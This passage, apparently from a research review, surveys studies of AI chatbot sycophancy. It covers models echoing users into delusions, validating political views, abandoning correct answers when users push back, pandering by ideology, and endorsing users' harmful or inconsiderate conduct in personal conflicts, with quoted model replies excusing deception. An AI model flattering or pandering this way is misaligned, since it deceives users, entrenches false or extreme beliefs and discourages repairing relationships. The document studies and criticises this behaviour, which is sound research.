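The simulation also leaves out other sources of information, such as friends, newspapers and doctors. Its settings suggest that outside evidence would help most at the beginning. When π is 0.8 and the user is undecided, the chatbot's reports are almost balanced, so one impartial outside report per round would tilt the evidence clearly towards the truth. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, 88% of the chatbot's reports support it. Since impartial reports favour the truth by only 60 to 40, she would need about four of them to offset each chatbot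 report. Chandra and colleagues note that people in these episodes often withdraw from their friends, which would leave them with less outside evidence when they need more.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They describe a person's belief by H, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a delusion, so that zero means undecided. If the person has no prior leaning and gets no outside evidence, H changes at this rate:

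rate of change = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

The first term is the pull of flattery, where a is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user times how much the user enjoys it. The second is the person's tendency to drift back to being undecided, whose strength is set by r. Because sinh grows faster and faster as H moves away from zero, this tendency is stronger for more extreme beliefs. If a is less than 2r, any belief fades back to indecision. If a is greater than 2r, the undecided state is unstable, and a slight leaning grows until the two terms balance. With r at 0.5 and a at 1.5, the person settles at a belief of about 84% or 16%.

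Outside evidence adds a steady push towards the truth. A weak push leaves a deluded person slightly less sure but still deluded, while a push above a certain strength means they can no longer settle on the false belief. This does not work if the chatbot picks evidence to suit the user, because that evidence is part of the flattery.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a later paper by the same team, simulated networks of people who are drawn towards both their chatbot's flattery and their friends' opinions. A small number of well-connected "teachers" could pull a whole network out of a delusion. The assumptions make this almost inevitable, because the teachers ignore everyone else and their views move further towards the truth without limit. The model is therefore more informative about how long teachers would take to correct a delusion than about whether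 they would succeed.

An agreeable chatbot can also mislead its user's friends. Konigsberg had each simulated user talk to a friend for ten rounds after finishing with the chatbot. When π was 0.8, the friend's final belief in the truth was 9.8 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. The shortfall was 9.4 points for friends of informed users, even though hardly any of those users were deluded.

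Konigsberg calls this contagion and argues that informed users pass on a subtle bias their friends cannot detect. A simpler explanation is that informed users learned little from a chatbot they did not trust. They stayed close to 50%, so they had less to teach their friends than someone who had spent the same time with an impartial adviser.

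## Political conversations with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

The users in these simulations have no stake in the answer and change their minds by a fixed rule. People who argue about guns or abortion usually have an opinion already and have often defended it. In three experiments with a total of 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how such opinions change when a chatbot validates or challenges them (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*).

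### Validation, challenge and a chat about pets

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control, and another to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives. A third discussed gun control with no special instructions, and a fourth talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

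The comparison group had a conversation about pets. People who rate the same opinion twice may answer differently the second time for no particular reason, and this group's ratings show how much of that change to expect.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the pets group. These figures apparently refer to the first experiment.

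Suppose one person rates gun control at 80 on a 100-point scale and another rates it at 20, a gap of 60 points. Shifts of this size would widen the gap to about 65 points after they talked to validating chatbots and narrow it to about 55 after they talked to challenging ones. This example assumes that both sides respond equally, which an average effect on extremity cannot establish. It does suggest that a few minutes of validation moves people only slightly further apart.

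The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used the newer GPT-5 and assigned participants to discuss abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Summarizing all three experiments, Rathje and colleagues report that validating chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while challenging chatbots made them less so. People consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk to them.

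Talking to a sycophantic chatbot also made participants more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People who think this highly of themselves may see less reason to compromise with an opponent, but the experiments did not test that.

### One-sided facts and validation

A chatbot that sides with its user usually both supplies facts that favour the user's view and makes the user feel good about holding it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. They dropped the uninstructed chatbot and split the validating and challenging ones into versions that gave facts and versions that did not. They tested these on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini so that the results would not depend on one company's model.

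In an invented example, a supporter of gun control talks to two validating chatbots. One cites studies in which background checks reduced shootings. The other tells her, without citing anything, that her concern for children's safety is admirable and her position is well thought out.

When the chatbots gave facts, people they validated ended up with more extreme attitudes than people they challenged. Without facts, the two groups' attitudes did not detectably differ. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation, so people seem to have liked the chatbots for validating them, while the facts changed their minds.

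This comparison does not show whether validation hardened attitudes or challenges softened them. Praise could also have had a small effect that went undetected when the versions without facts were compared.

Other experiments partly support this result. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, a chatbot's choice of examples also seemed to matter more than its flattering tone. In the ranked-choice voting experiment in *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, slanted information had more effect than a sycophantic tone. The tone still had some effect, perhaps because many people had no settled opinion about the policy. Slanted information had more effect on people who believed that machines are objective.

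These findings suggest that a chatbot that is warm towards users but gives facts from both sides might keep much of the enjoyment without making opinions more extreme. The third experiment did not test this idea, because none of its four chatbot versions worked this way.

### Chatbots with no instructions to flatter

Most people don't tell a chatbot to validate them, so the uninstructed version is closest to everyday use. According to Iyer, the uninstructed GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, though Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would.

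This may be because GPT-4o did not flatter people much when they discussed gun control, or because its flattery was too mild to have a measurable effect. A later study of a different model shows that a chatbot can agree with users a great deal without visibly changing their opinions more than other versions of it do.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personalities. They instructed an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when appropriate, gave two others mild or strong instructions to be sycophantic, and gave the last no such instructions. On three sets of test questions with two possible answers, the uninstructed model chose the answer matching the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time. A model unaffected by the user's view would average 50%. On one of these sets, the objective version matched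 the user's view 55% of the time, compared with 72% for the uninstructed one.

The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics, and stricter moderation of social media.

| Version in Naveed and Fain | Factual answers still correct after a user pushed back | Discussions after which the opinion changed | Discussions after which it was further from neutral | Discussions after which confidence fell |
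|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

(The factual answers come from a separate test without human participants.)

The strongly sycophantic version abandoned the truth far more readily than the uninstructed one, but people's opinions changed about equally often with either. The objective version seems to have strengthened fewer opinions, though Naveed and Fain report those percentages only descriptively. They found that people who used it had higher odds of losing confidence than users of the uninstructed version, but the overall test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after they corrected for the number of outcomes.

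The study had about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed shifts as small as those in the gun control experiment. Its topics were also less partisan. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. No group discussed an unrelated subject for comparison, so some of the rise may have come from thinking about the topic and answering the question again.

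Participants rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also least satisfied with the objective version. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than its default did not improve its ratings, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable.

### What chatbots tell people on the left and right

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT-4o and Grok to see whether conservatives and liberals get different answers to the same question. A chatbot's average agreement with its users does not show this. They used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to play the user.

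Each simulated user had one of five political identities, from far left to far right, and one of three manners: confrontational, curious or sympathetic. They discussed immigration, elections and vaccines in short messages, without stating their ideology, and tried to win the chatbot over. When a simulated user judged that it had succeeded, or that it never would, it ended the conversation with a codeword.

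*AI Pandering* reports that chatbots in the audit came to endorse the user's original view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and it describes pandering as strongest with extreme and confrontational users. The codewords complicate the claim about confrontational users, who reported winning ChatGPT over in 50 to 89% of conversations, depending on their politics, compared with 68 to 98% for sympathetic users. Confrontational users may be harder to satisfy even when the chatbot does more to find common ground.

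A chatbot can also agree with both sides without contradicting itself. For example, a person could honestly accept both the far-right user's claim that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act and the mainstream liberal's claim that US elections are overwhelmingly secure.

The factual questions at the end of each conversation are a clearer test, because every simulated user asked them in the same words. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to more than 85% of centrist and liberal users but to only about 60 to 70% of far-right ones. The remaining replies tended to be softer versions of much the same answer, which either mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" first or said, with qualifications, that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud.

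On other questions the chatbots hardly adapted. ChatGPT nearly always rejected the suggestion that vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the user's politics, and it attributed global warming to human activity. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt when a question leaves room for hedging, but not when a hedge would look like medical misinformation.

Recommendations varied much more. Grok made 95% of its recommendations of right-wing news outlets to the two conservative identities, and 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones. The chatbots also adapted on nonpolitical subjects. The far-left user received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, when equal treatment would have meant 20%. These recommendations could matter more than a slightly softened answer, since a person who follows them will keep reading one-sided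 sources after the conversation ends.

Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. To see whether anything similar happens with real users, they analyzed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. They listed 60 pairs of terms that liberals and conservatives use for the same thing, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant", and scored the user's and the chatbot's language separately, from −1 for purely liberal vocabulary to +1 for purely conservative vocabulary. They excluded conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

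In 7,674 political conversations, each additional point in the score for a user's political vocabulary predicted an additional 0.32 points in ChatGPT's score. The figure was 0.42 when comparing different conversations by the same person, so the pattern does not come only from differences between users. This suggests that ChatGPT picks up people's political language, but using a person's words is a weaker form of accommodation than endorsing their opinion.

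### How memory increases agreement

In a short experiment, the chatbot has no earlier conversations with the participant to draw on. Many people now use chatbots that store details from past conversations, which gives the chatbots more information to adapt to. Researchers from Pennsylvania State University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 people and examined how this context changed the behaviour of five models.

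Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes how context made four of the five models more agreeable. The largest increase came when the model had a short profile of the user in its memory. Mirroring of the user's political views increased when the model could accurately infer those views from the conversations. A long history of recipe requests might therefore make a chatbot more agreeable without bringing its politics any closer to the user's.

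These results suggest that the uninstructed chatbot in the gun control experiment may have been less agreeable than one that had months of context about its user. But the sample was small, and the reported findings concern what the models wrote rather than whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Why chatbots can pander and still pull towards the centre

An analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* seems to point the other way. Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots against tens of thousands of real survey answers about policy and society. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, every major chatbot nudged people towards more moderate views. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. Most people would therefore move slightly towards the chatbot's position, including those at the far end of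 its own side, who would move towards the middle. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), Burn-Murdoch argues that AI tends to push users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment.

Both findings can be true because they compare the chatbot's answer with different things. The audit compared answers given to different users. The newspaper's analysis considered where an answer lies relative to the user's own position. A simple formula shows how an answer can pass both tests:

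chatbot's position = default + s × (user's position − default)

Here s is how far the chatbot moves from its default position towards the user's, as a share of the distance between them. Suppose positions run from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, the default is 45 and s is 0.5. A user at 90 gets an answer at 67.5, and a user at 10 gets one at 27.5. The chatbot is pandering, since the two answers are 40 points apart, but each answer is closer to the centre than the user who received it. A user at 50 gets an answer at 47.5, a slight push to the left.

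The numbers are invented, but the WildChat result gives an estimate of 0.32 for s in vocabulary. If memory or a long argument raises s, the pull towards the centre weakens, and it disappears when s reaches 1. This could explain why a persistent simulated user often got the chatbot to agree completely, even if the same chatbot gives moderate answers to ordinary survey questions.

The default positions may be harder to characterize than the newspaper's summary implies, because a chatbot's source recommendations can lean one way while the arguments it accepts lean another. Grok recommended conservative news sources to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did, which fits its reputation. But Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok was, if anything, less likely than ChatGPT to agree with conservative positions in conversation.

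An answer between the user's view and the centre could also move people in either direction. Someone at 90 might take it as a correction and become more moderate, or as confirmation from a neutral source and become surer. GPT-4o without instructions had no clear effect on extremity, which is compatible with some people reacting the first way and others the second.

### Whether people discount a chatbot that disagrees

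A moderate answer changes little if people dismiss it as biased. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the challenging chatbots as highly biased and the validating ones as unbiased. Both had instructions to respond to the user's opinion in a fixed way regardless of its merits, so the validating ones were biased too.

This is roughly the reverse of how a careful user should treat a sycophant. In the earlier example, an adviser agrees with the user 95% of the time when she is right and 90% of the time when she is wrong. Disagreement is twice as likely when she is wrong (10% against 5%), so one disagreement should reduce her confidence that she is right from 50% to 33%. Disagreement from a chatbot that normally agrees deserves more attention, unless someone has instructed it to disagree.

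People may miss sycophancy because it doesn't always sound like flattery. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports an experiment in which a chatbot changed its opinions to match the user's. Participants became sceptical when the chatbot also complimented and reassured them, but when it kept a neutral tone, they noticed the changes much less and in many cases found it more authentic.

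*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a mathematical model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how its advice makes the user feel. In the model, users who understand this can correct for the predictable political slant, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the slant mistake it for information.

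A chatbot that disagrees with people persuades them less when they suspect it of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their side. This group was less persuaded than people who read a neutral message.

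However, the challenging chatbots in the political experiments still made attitudes less extreme and less certain, even though participants considered them biased. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot arguing against people's views shifted their opinions more than either of the other two types tested. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots posing as partisans also reduced hostility when they defied expectations.

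In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots instructed to persuade them from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed the most open to persuasion, while some with more extreme views appeared to become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This pattern comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so the possible backfire effect still needs to be tested. An average reduction in extremity could hide a minority who became more extreme.

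Agreeable chatbots might also affect how people later talk to each other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, participants went on to discuss the issue with another person. Those who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views used more expressions of agreement than the other groups. They may have copied the chatbot's manner, which could make a disagreement more pleasant without bringing the two positions closer.

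## Chatbot advice about personal conflicts

Personal conflicts, unlike most political conversations with a chatbot, involve someone the user knows, such as a friend, partner or relative. The chatbot gets only the user's account of what happened. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots approve of what their users did and tested whether approval makes people less willing to repair the relationship.

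### How often chatbots approve

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, nearly all from the forum site Reddit. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected posts whose top-voted comment answered yes. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park after finding no bins. The third set contained 6,560 sentences in which people mentioned doing or considering something potentially harmful, in 20 categories such as deception, self-harm and irresponsibility. One person had considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

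The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven that anyone can download: three from Meta's Llama family, two from Mistral, and one each from DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, so the results describe older models.

For the advice requests and the harmful sentences, GPT-4o sorted every reply into one of four groups: explicit approval of the user's action, explicit disapproval, implied approval, or neither. The main measure uses only the first two:

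action endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts for each model. On the advice requests, GPT-4o explicitly approved 577 times and disapproved 55 times, an approval rate of 91%. Human replies to the same requests approved 369 times and disapproved 574 times, a rate of 39%.

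| Prompts | Human endorsement rate | Average rate of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| 6,560 sentences about harmful actions | no human replies | 47% |

(The 87% is an average calculated from the published counts.)

### What "49% more often" means

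Cheng and colleagues say in summary of these results that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On the advice requests, the models' average of 87% was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39% and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models' rate at about 58% (39 × 1.49). Many readers will take the figure as relative, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* did in describing a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view.

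The overall figure of 49% also seems to be in percentage points, since it is close to the average of the figures for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). A relative increase cannot be calculated across all three sets, because the human rate for the second was zero and the third had no human replies. The usual reading of the headline figure, as a relative increase, therefore understates the gap in endorsement rates.

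However, those rates leave out most of the replies. About 70% of the answers to the advice requests, from people and models alike, contained no explicit verdict. Including them gives a different picture:

| Replies to the advice requests | Humans | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 12% | 25% |
| Explicit disapproval | 19% | 3% |
| No explicit verdict | 68% | 72% |

As a share of all replies, the models approved about twice as often as people did, a gap of 13 percentage points rather than 48. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, explicitly approved no more often than people. Disapproval differed more, with people about six times as likely as the models to tell the person asking for advice that they were wrong. The very high endorsement rates thus arise partly because chatbots approve of users more often, but more because they hardly ever criticize them.

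Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to exclude replies without a verdict. Two human annotators who sorted a sample into all four groups agreed only 49% of the time, mostly because they could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. They agreed on 84% of the clear approvals and disapprovals. The models also approved more often than humans when the researchers counted implied approval, so the exclusion changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

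Excluding replies that gave no verdict matters even more for the harmful sentences. The models explicitly approved of these sentences in about 10% of all replies, but in 47% of the replies that gave a verdict. GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on 502 of its 6,421 replies. Rates ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, with Gemini at 25% and Claude at 29%. Some of the sentences may have seemed less harmful without the rest of the post. Still, when two annotators checked a sample, one judged 85% of the sentences harmful to affirm and the other 97%.

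The Reddit posts avoid the problem of missing verdicts because the models had to say whether the poster was in the wrong. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, and in 56% when they could answer freely. GPT-4o called the park visitor's intention to clean up "commendable". But the set contained only people whom Reddit had condemned, and random verdicts would also have cleared about half of them. To show that a model favours users rather than judging disputes poorly, researchers would also need to know how often it condemns people whom Reddit cleared. The advice requests are better evidence that models favour users, because they did not come from people already judged to be wrong.

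### Strangers as the human standard

Most of the human replies were top-voted Reddit comments, and some were harsh. One commenter called a person selfish and "deluded" after they had asked for a sympathetic hearing. A friend might have been kinder or avoided the subject.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this problem in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). According to extracts in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a blog post about the exchange, Meng argued that highly rated comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single human standard is ideal, because people use the same chatbot for advice, assistance and a neutral outside opinion. They had chosen people with no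 stake in the dispute as their standard because users often expect a chatbot to be impartial. They added that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results, and that nobody knows whether comparing chatbots with friends would widen or narrow the gap.

The meaning of the first part of the study depends on whether friends approve as often as chatbots do. If they do, a person who asks a chatbot instead of a friend gets about the same amount of flattery. The comparison with strangers does show that chatbots are poor substitutes for an impartial outsider, which many people want when they ask whether they were wrong.

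### Two experiments with written disputes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance, on a total of 2,405 people in the United States. The first two experiments used four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole in which Reddit users had found the poster at fault but GPT-4o's answer had been that the poster was not at fault.

In one scenario, a man visits his brother's house at Christmas and tells their parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and cries for the rest of the holiday. Participants imagined being the man and read one of two replies. The sycophantic reply, written by GPT-4o, said that he had handled things as cautiously as possible and should not feel guilty. For the other reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite that answer to follow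 the arguments of a Reddit comment, so it told him that he was in the wrong and had been inconsiderate. Participants did not know how Reddit users had voted.

Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how right "their" behaviour had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Three more questions measured repair intention by asking whether they should apologize, do something to improve the situation, and change something about themselves to keep it from happening again.

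### A live chat about a real conflict

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and excluded about half because they had not experienced anything "very similar" to one of four example situations. In one example, someone goes to an ex's art show without telling their partner, and in another, someone leaves a sibling out of a small party. The researchers wanted low-stakes disputes in which reasonable people could take either side.

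Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to be polite and empathic.

| Experiment in Cheng and colleagues | Participants | How right people felt, sycophantic against disapproving | Repair intention, sycophantic against disapproving |
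|---|---|---|---|
| Written disputes, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Written disputes, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The percentages are relative to the disapproving group's average, so they depend on where the scale starts. In the live chat, the average rating of one's own conduct rose from roughly 4.2 to 5.2, or 25%. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would rise from 3.2 to 4.2, or about a third.

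The live chat matters most because people were judging their own conduct towards someone they knew. Repair intention averaged about 4.4 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.9 in the other group (95% interval for the difference, 0.22 to 0.75 points). This is a small effect, about 0.26 when standardized. The effect on feeling right was larger, with a d of about 0.6. Both groups averaged slightly above the middle of the scale for repair intention, so the typical user of the sycophantic chatbot had not ruled out making amends.

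Effects were probably larger with the written disputes because participants had no history with the people involved and knew little beyond the story and the chatbot's reply. The researchers had also picked disputes on which GPT-4o and Reddit disagreed, so each side had a plausible case. People with a real conflict had already formed a view of it and could argue with the chatbot.

### The letters

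The messages participants wrote to the other person are the study's closest measure of behaviour. In the disapproving condition, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the difference is large, and it shows that the chatbot's replies affected what people wrote as well as their ratings.

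The letter experiment is weaker evidence about real apologies. Participants wrote to fictional characters, such as a sister-in-law, so they had nothing to lose by apologizing and never had to face the recipient. The researchers also asked them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read. The live chats were about conflicts with real friends or relatives, but the researchers measured only intentions and did not check whether anyone apologized.

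Another unplanned analysis examined the chatbots' messages in the live conversations. The sycophantic chatbot encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving one did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrow focus on the user may reduce willingness to make amends. That is plausible, but the chatbots' instructions may have produced the difference between them, because a chatbot that has to argue that the user behaved badly will naturally explain why the other person was hurt. The researchers also did not vary perspective-taking separately from approval, so they cannot tell how much of the effect comes from perspective-taking.

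### Trust, tone and labels

People rated replies from the chatbot that sided with them 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more. The evidence for "dependence" in the paper's title is the question about using the chatbot again. People answered it after a single session, so their answers show an inclination to return but not whether they formed a habit.

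Few people seem to have thought the sycophantic chatbot was biased. In unprompted written comments, 7% of its users described it as objective or neutral, compared with 8% of those who used the disapproving chatbot. According to Stanford (2026), people may have missed the sycophancy because chatbots used academic-sounding language and seldom wrote that the user was "right". When one user asked about having pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

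Sycophancy had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This does not establish that seeing it as objective made them easier to influence, because they rated its objectivity after reading the reply, and being convinced by the reply may have raised their ratings.

The first written experiment also varied the tone, making half the replies warm and informal, with phrases such as "Hey there", and half machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their repair intention, and did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either. It did affect trust in the replies' integrity, which was about 0.6 points higher for sycophantic replies than for disapproving ones when the tone was machine-like, but nearly the same for both when it was warm. This fits the University of Florida experiment, in which compliments made people sceptical of an agreeable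 chatbot.

In the second written experiment, participants read the machine-like replies. The researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply, while the other half believed a chatbot had. People rated the supposed human higher on quality and trust, and were more willing to return to them for advice. The label did not significantly change how right people felt, their intention to repair the relationship, or the effect of sycophancy on either.

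A plainer style could still reduce the effect of sycophancy somewhat, so the technology news site The Decoder went too far in concluding that attempts to counteract the effect had "failed entirely". In the tone experiment, sycophancy reduced repair intention by 1.34 points when the tone was machine-like, and the interval for the difference between tones allows for a reduction up to 0.65 points larger when the tone was warm. The label was also a weak remedy, because it identified the adviser as an AI without mentioning its tendency to agree. Even the explicit warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested had no significant effect on repair intention.

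### A comparison chatbot that took the other side

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval. No group read a neutral reply, and nobody rated the conflict without reading any advice, so the results do not show which kind of advice changed people's ratings.

In the live chat, repair intention averaged about 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after disapproval. Depending on how people would have scored without any advice, the sycophantic chatbot may have made them less willing to make amends, the disapproving one may have made them more willing, or both. In the gun control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, validation and challenge moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the same happened with personal conflicts, sycophancy would account for about half of the difference, or a quarter of a point, but that pattern may not hold there.

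Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a neutral condition, which they did because people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicit approval. For example, if a woman describes how she left her sister out of a party and the chatbot only offers tips for planning the next one, she may reasonably take the reply to mean that she did nothing wrong.

But this doesn't fully justify the omission. If a neutral reply has the same effect as an approving one, that is an important result, because chatbots would then have to raise objections to avoid encouraging their users. Adding a group that received no advice, or measuring repair intention both before and after the chat, would also have avoided the problem.

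The comparison is more useful for judging what would change if ordinary chatbots became more critical. To see whether their sycophantic chatbot resembled commercial ones, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply at each point in the experiment's conversations. Both models endorsed users' actions at rates close to the sycophantic chatbot's. If the check ignored replies without a verdict, as the main measure does, it may exaggerate the similarity. A commercial chatbot could give a verdict in only a third of its replies, nearly always in the user's favour, and would then have a high endorsement rate despite being milder than a chatbot instructed to defend the user throughout.

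### The same question with a neutral chatbot

Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, later worked with Ibrahim and colleagues on studies that did include a neutral chatbot. The team reasoned that affirming people and challenging them might each have separate effects, and wanted to isolate the effects of affirming them. Since models tend to approve of users even without instructions, the researchers had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply, then used a language model to remove anything that validated or affirmed the user.

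In one of these studies, a preregistered study of interpersonal conflict with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a sycophantic conversation gives people a worse opinion of the other person in the conflict. That might explain why users in their three-week study became less satisfied with their social lives. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no less inclined to take that person's perspective.

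Sample size is unlikely to explain this result. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the two chatbots, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17, which is smaller than the effect on repair intention in the live chat.

This study doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because it measured how much people blamed the other person, while they measured how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. A man may become surer that he was right to announce the pregnancy, and less inclined to apologize for it, without blaming his sister-in-law for crying. The study does count against one proposed explanation for why people become less willing to make amends, that sycophantic chatbots make them stop considering the other side. People who used a sycophantic chatbot apparently considered the other side no less than people who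 used a neutral one.

Another possibility is that the chatbot's disapproval caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments. A chatbot that argues for the other person could easily increase perspective-taking and apologies, even if a sycophantic one barely changes either. The certainty results in the three-week study fit this explanation, since users of the sycophantic chatbot differed detectably in certainty from users of the challenging one but not from users of the neutral one.

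A third explanation is that people took neutral replies as approval, so both groups in the follow-up received much the same treatment. Cheng and colleagues omitted a neutral condition because of this possibility. It seems less likely with the neutral chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues built, because people in a separate experiment rated the sycophantic version well above the neutral one for validating them and recognizing their strengths (d = 0.73).

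The evidence indicates that people whose chatbot defends their conduct feel more justified and less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot criticizes it. It does not yet show that flattery makes people less willing to make amends than impartial advice would. The experiments that measured willingness to make amends had no impartial adviser, and the one that had an impartial adviser measured blame and perspective-taking instead.

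### Whether people should have apologized more

Cheng and colleagues say that sycophancy distorts people's judgment. That description fits the written disputes, where most outsiders thought the person was wrong, better than the live chat, for which the researchers deliberately looked for conflicts in which either side might be right. The disapproving chatbot condemned its users whatever they had done, so some who became more willing to apologize may have had little to apologize for. For example, a woman who upset her brother by keeping her party small might reasonably decide to explain her choice without apologizing.

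Even so, making amends can be worthwhile when nobody was clearly at fault. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published with the study. Perry told Scientific American that friction with other people is unpleasant but teaches us how to get along with them, and that distorted feedback makes us worse at it. Her claim is about long-term effects, which researchers cannot test in a single conversation.

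Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who also had no part in the study, thinks it may understate how sycophantic chatbots can be, because agreement tends to increase over long interactions and small changes in wording can reverse a model's moral verdict. The Penn State findings on memory are consistent with her point about long interactions. A change in wording, however, might also turn approval into criticism.

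According to Simanaitis Says, Meng warned in a letter that less agreeable chatbots might seem less empathetic and useful, and that fewer people might then use them. The tone experiment is mildly reassuring about empathy, because it suggests that a chatbot can criticize someone warmly without losing its influence. It did not test whether people would keep returning to a critical chatbot, and on average participants were less willing to return to the adviser that disapproved of them.

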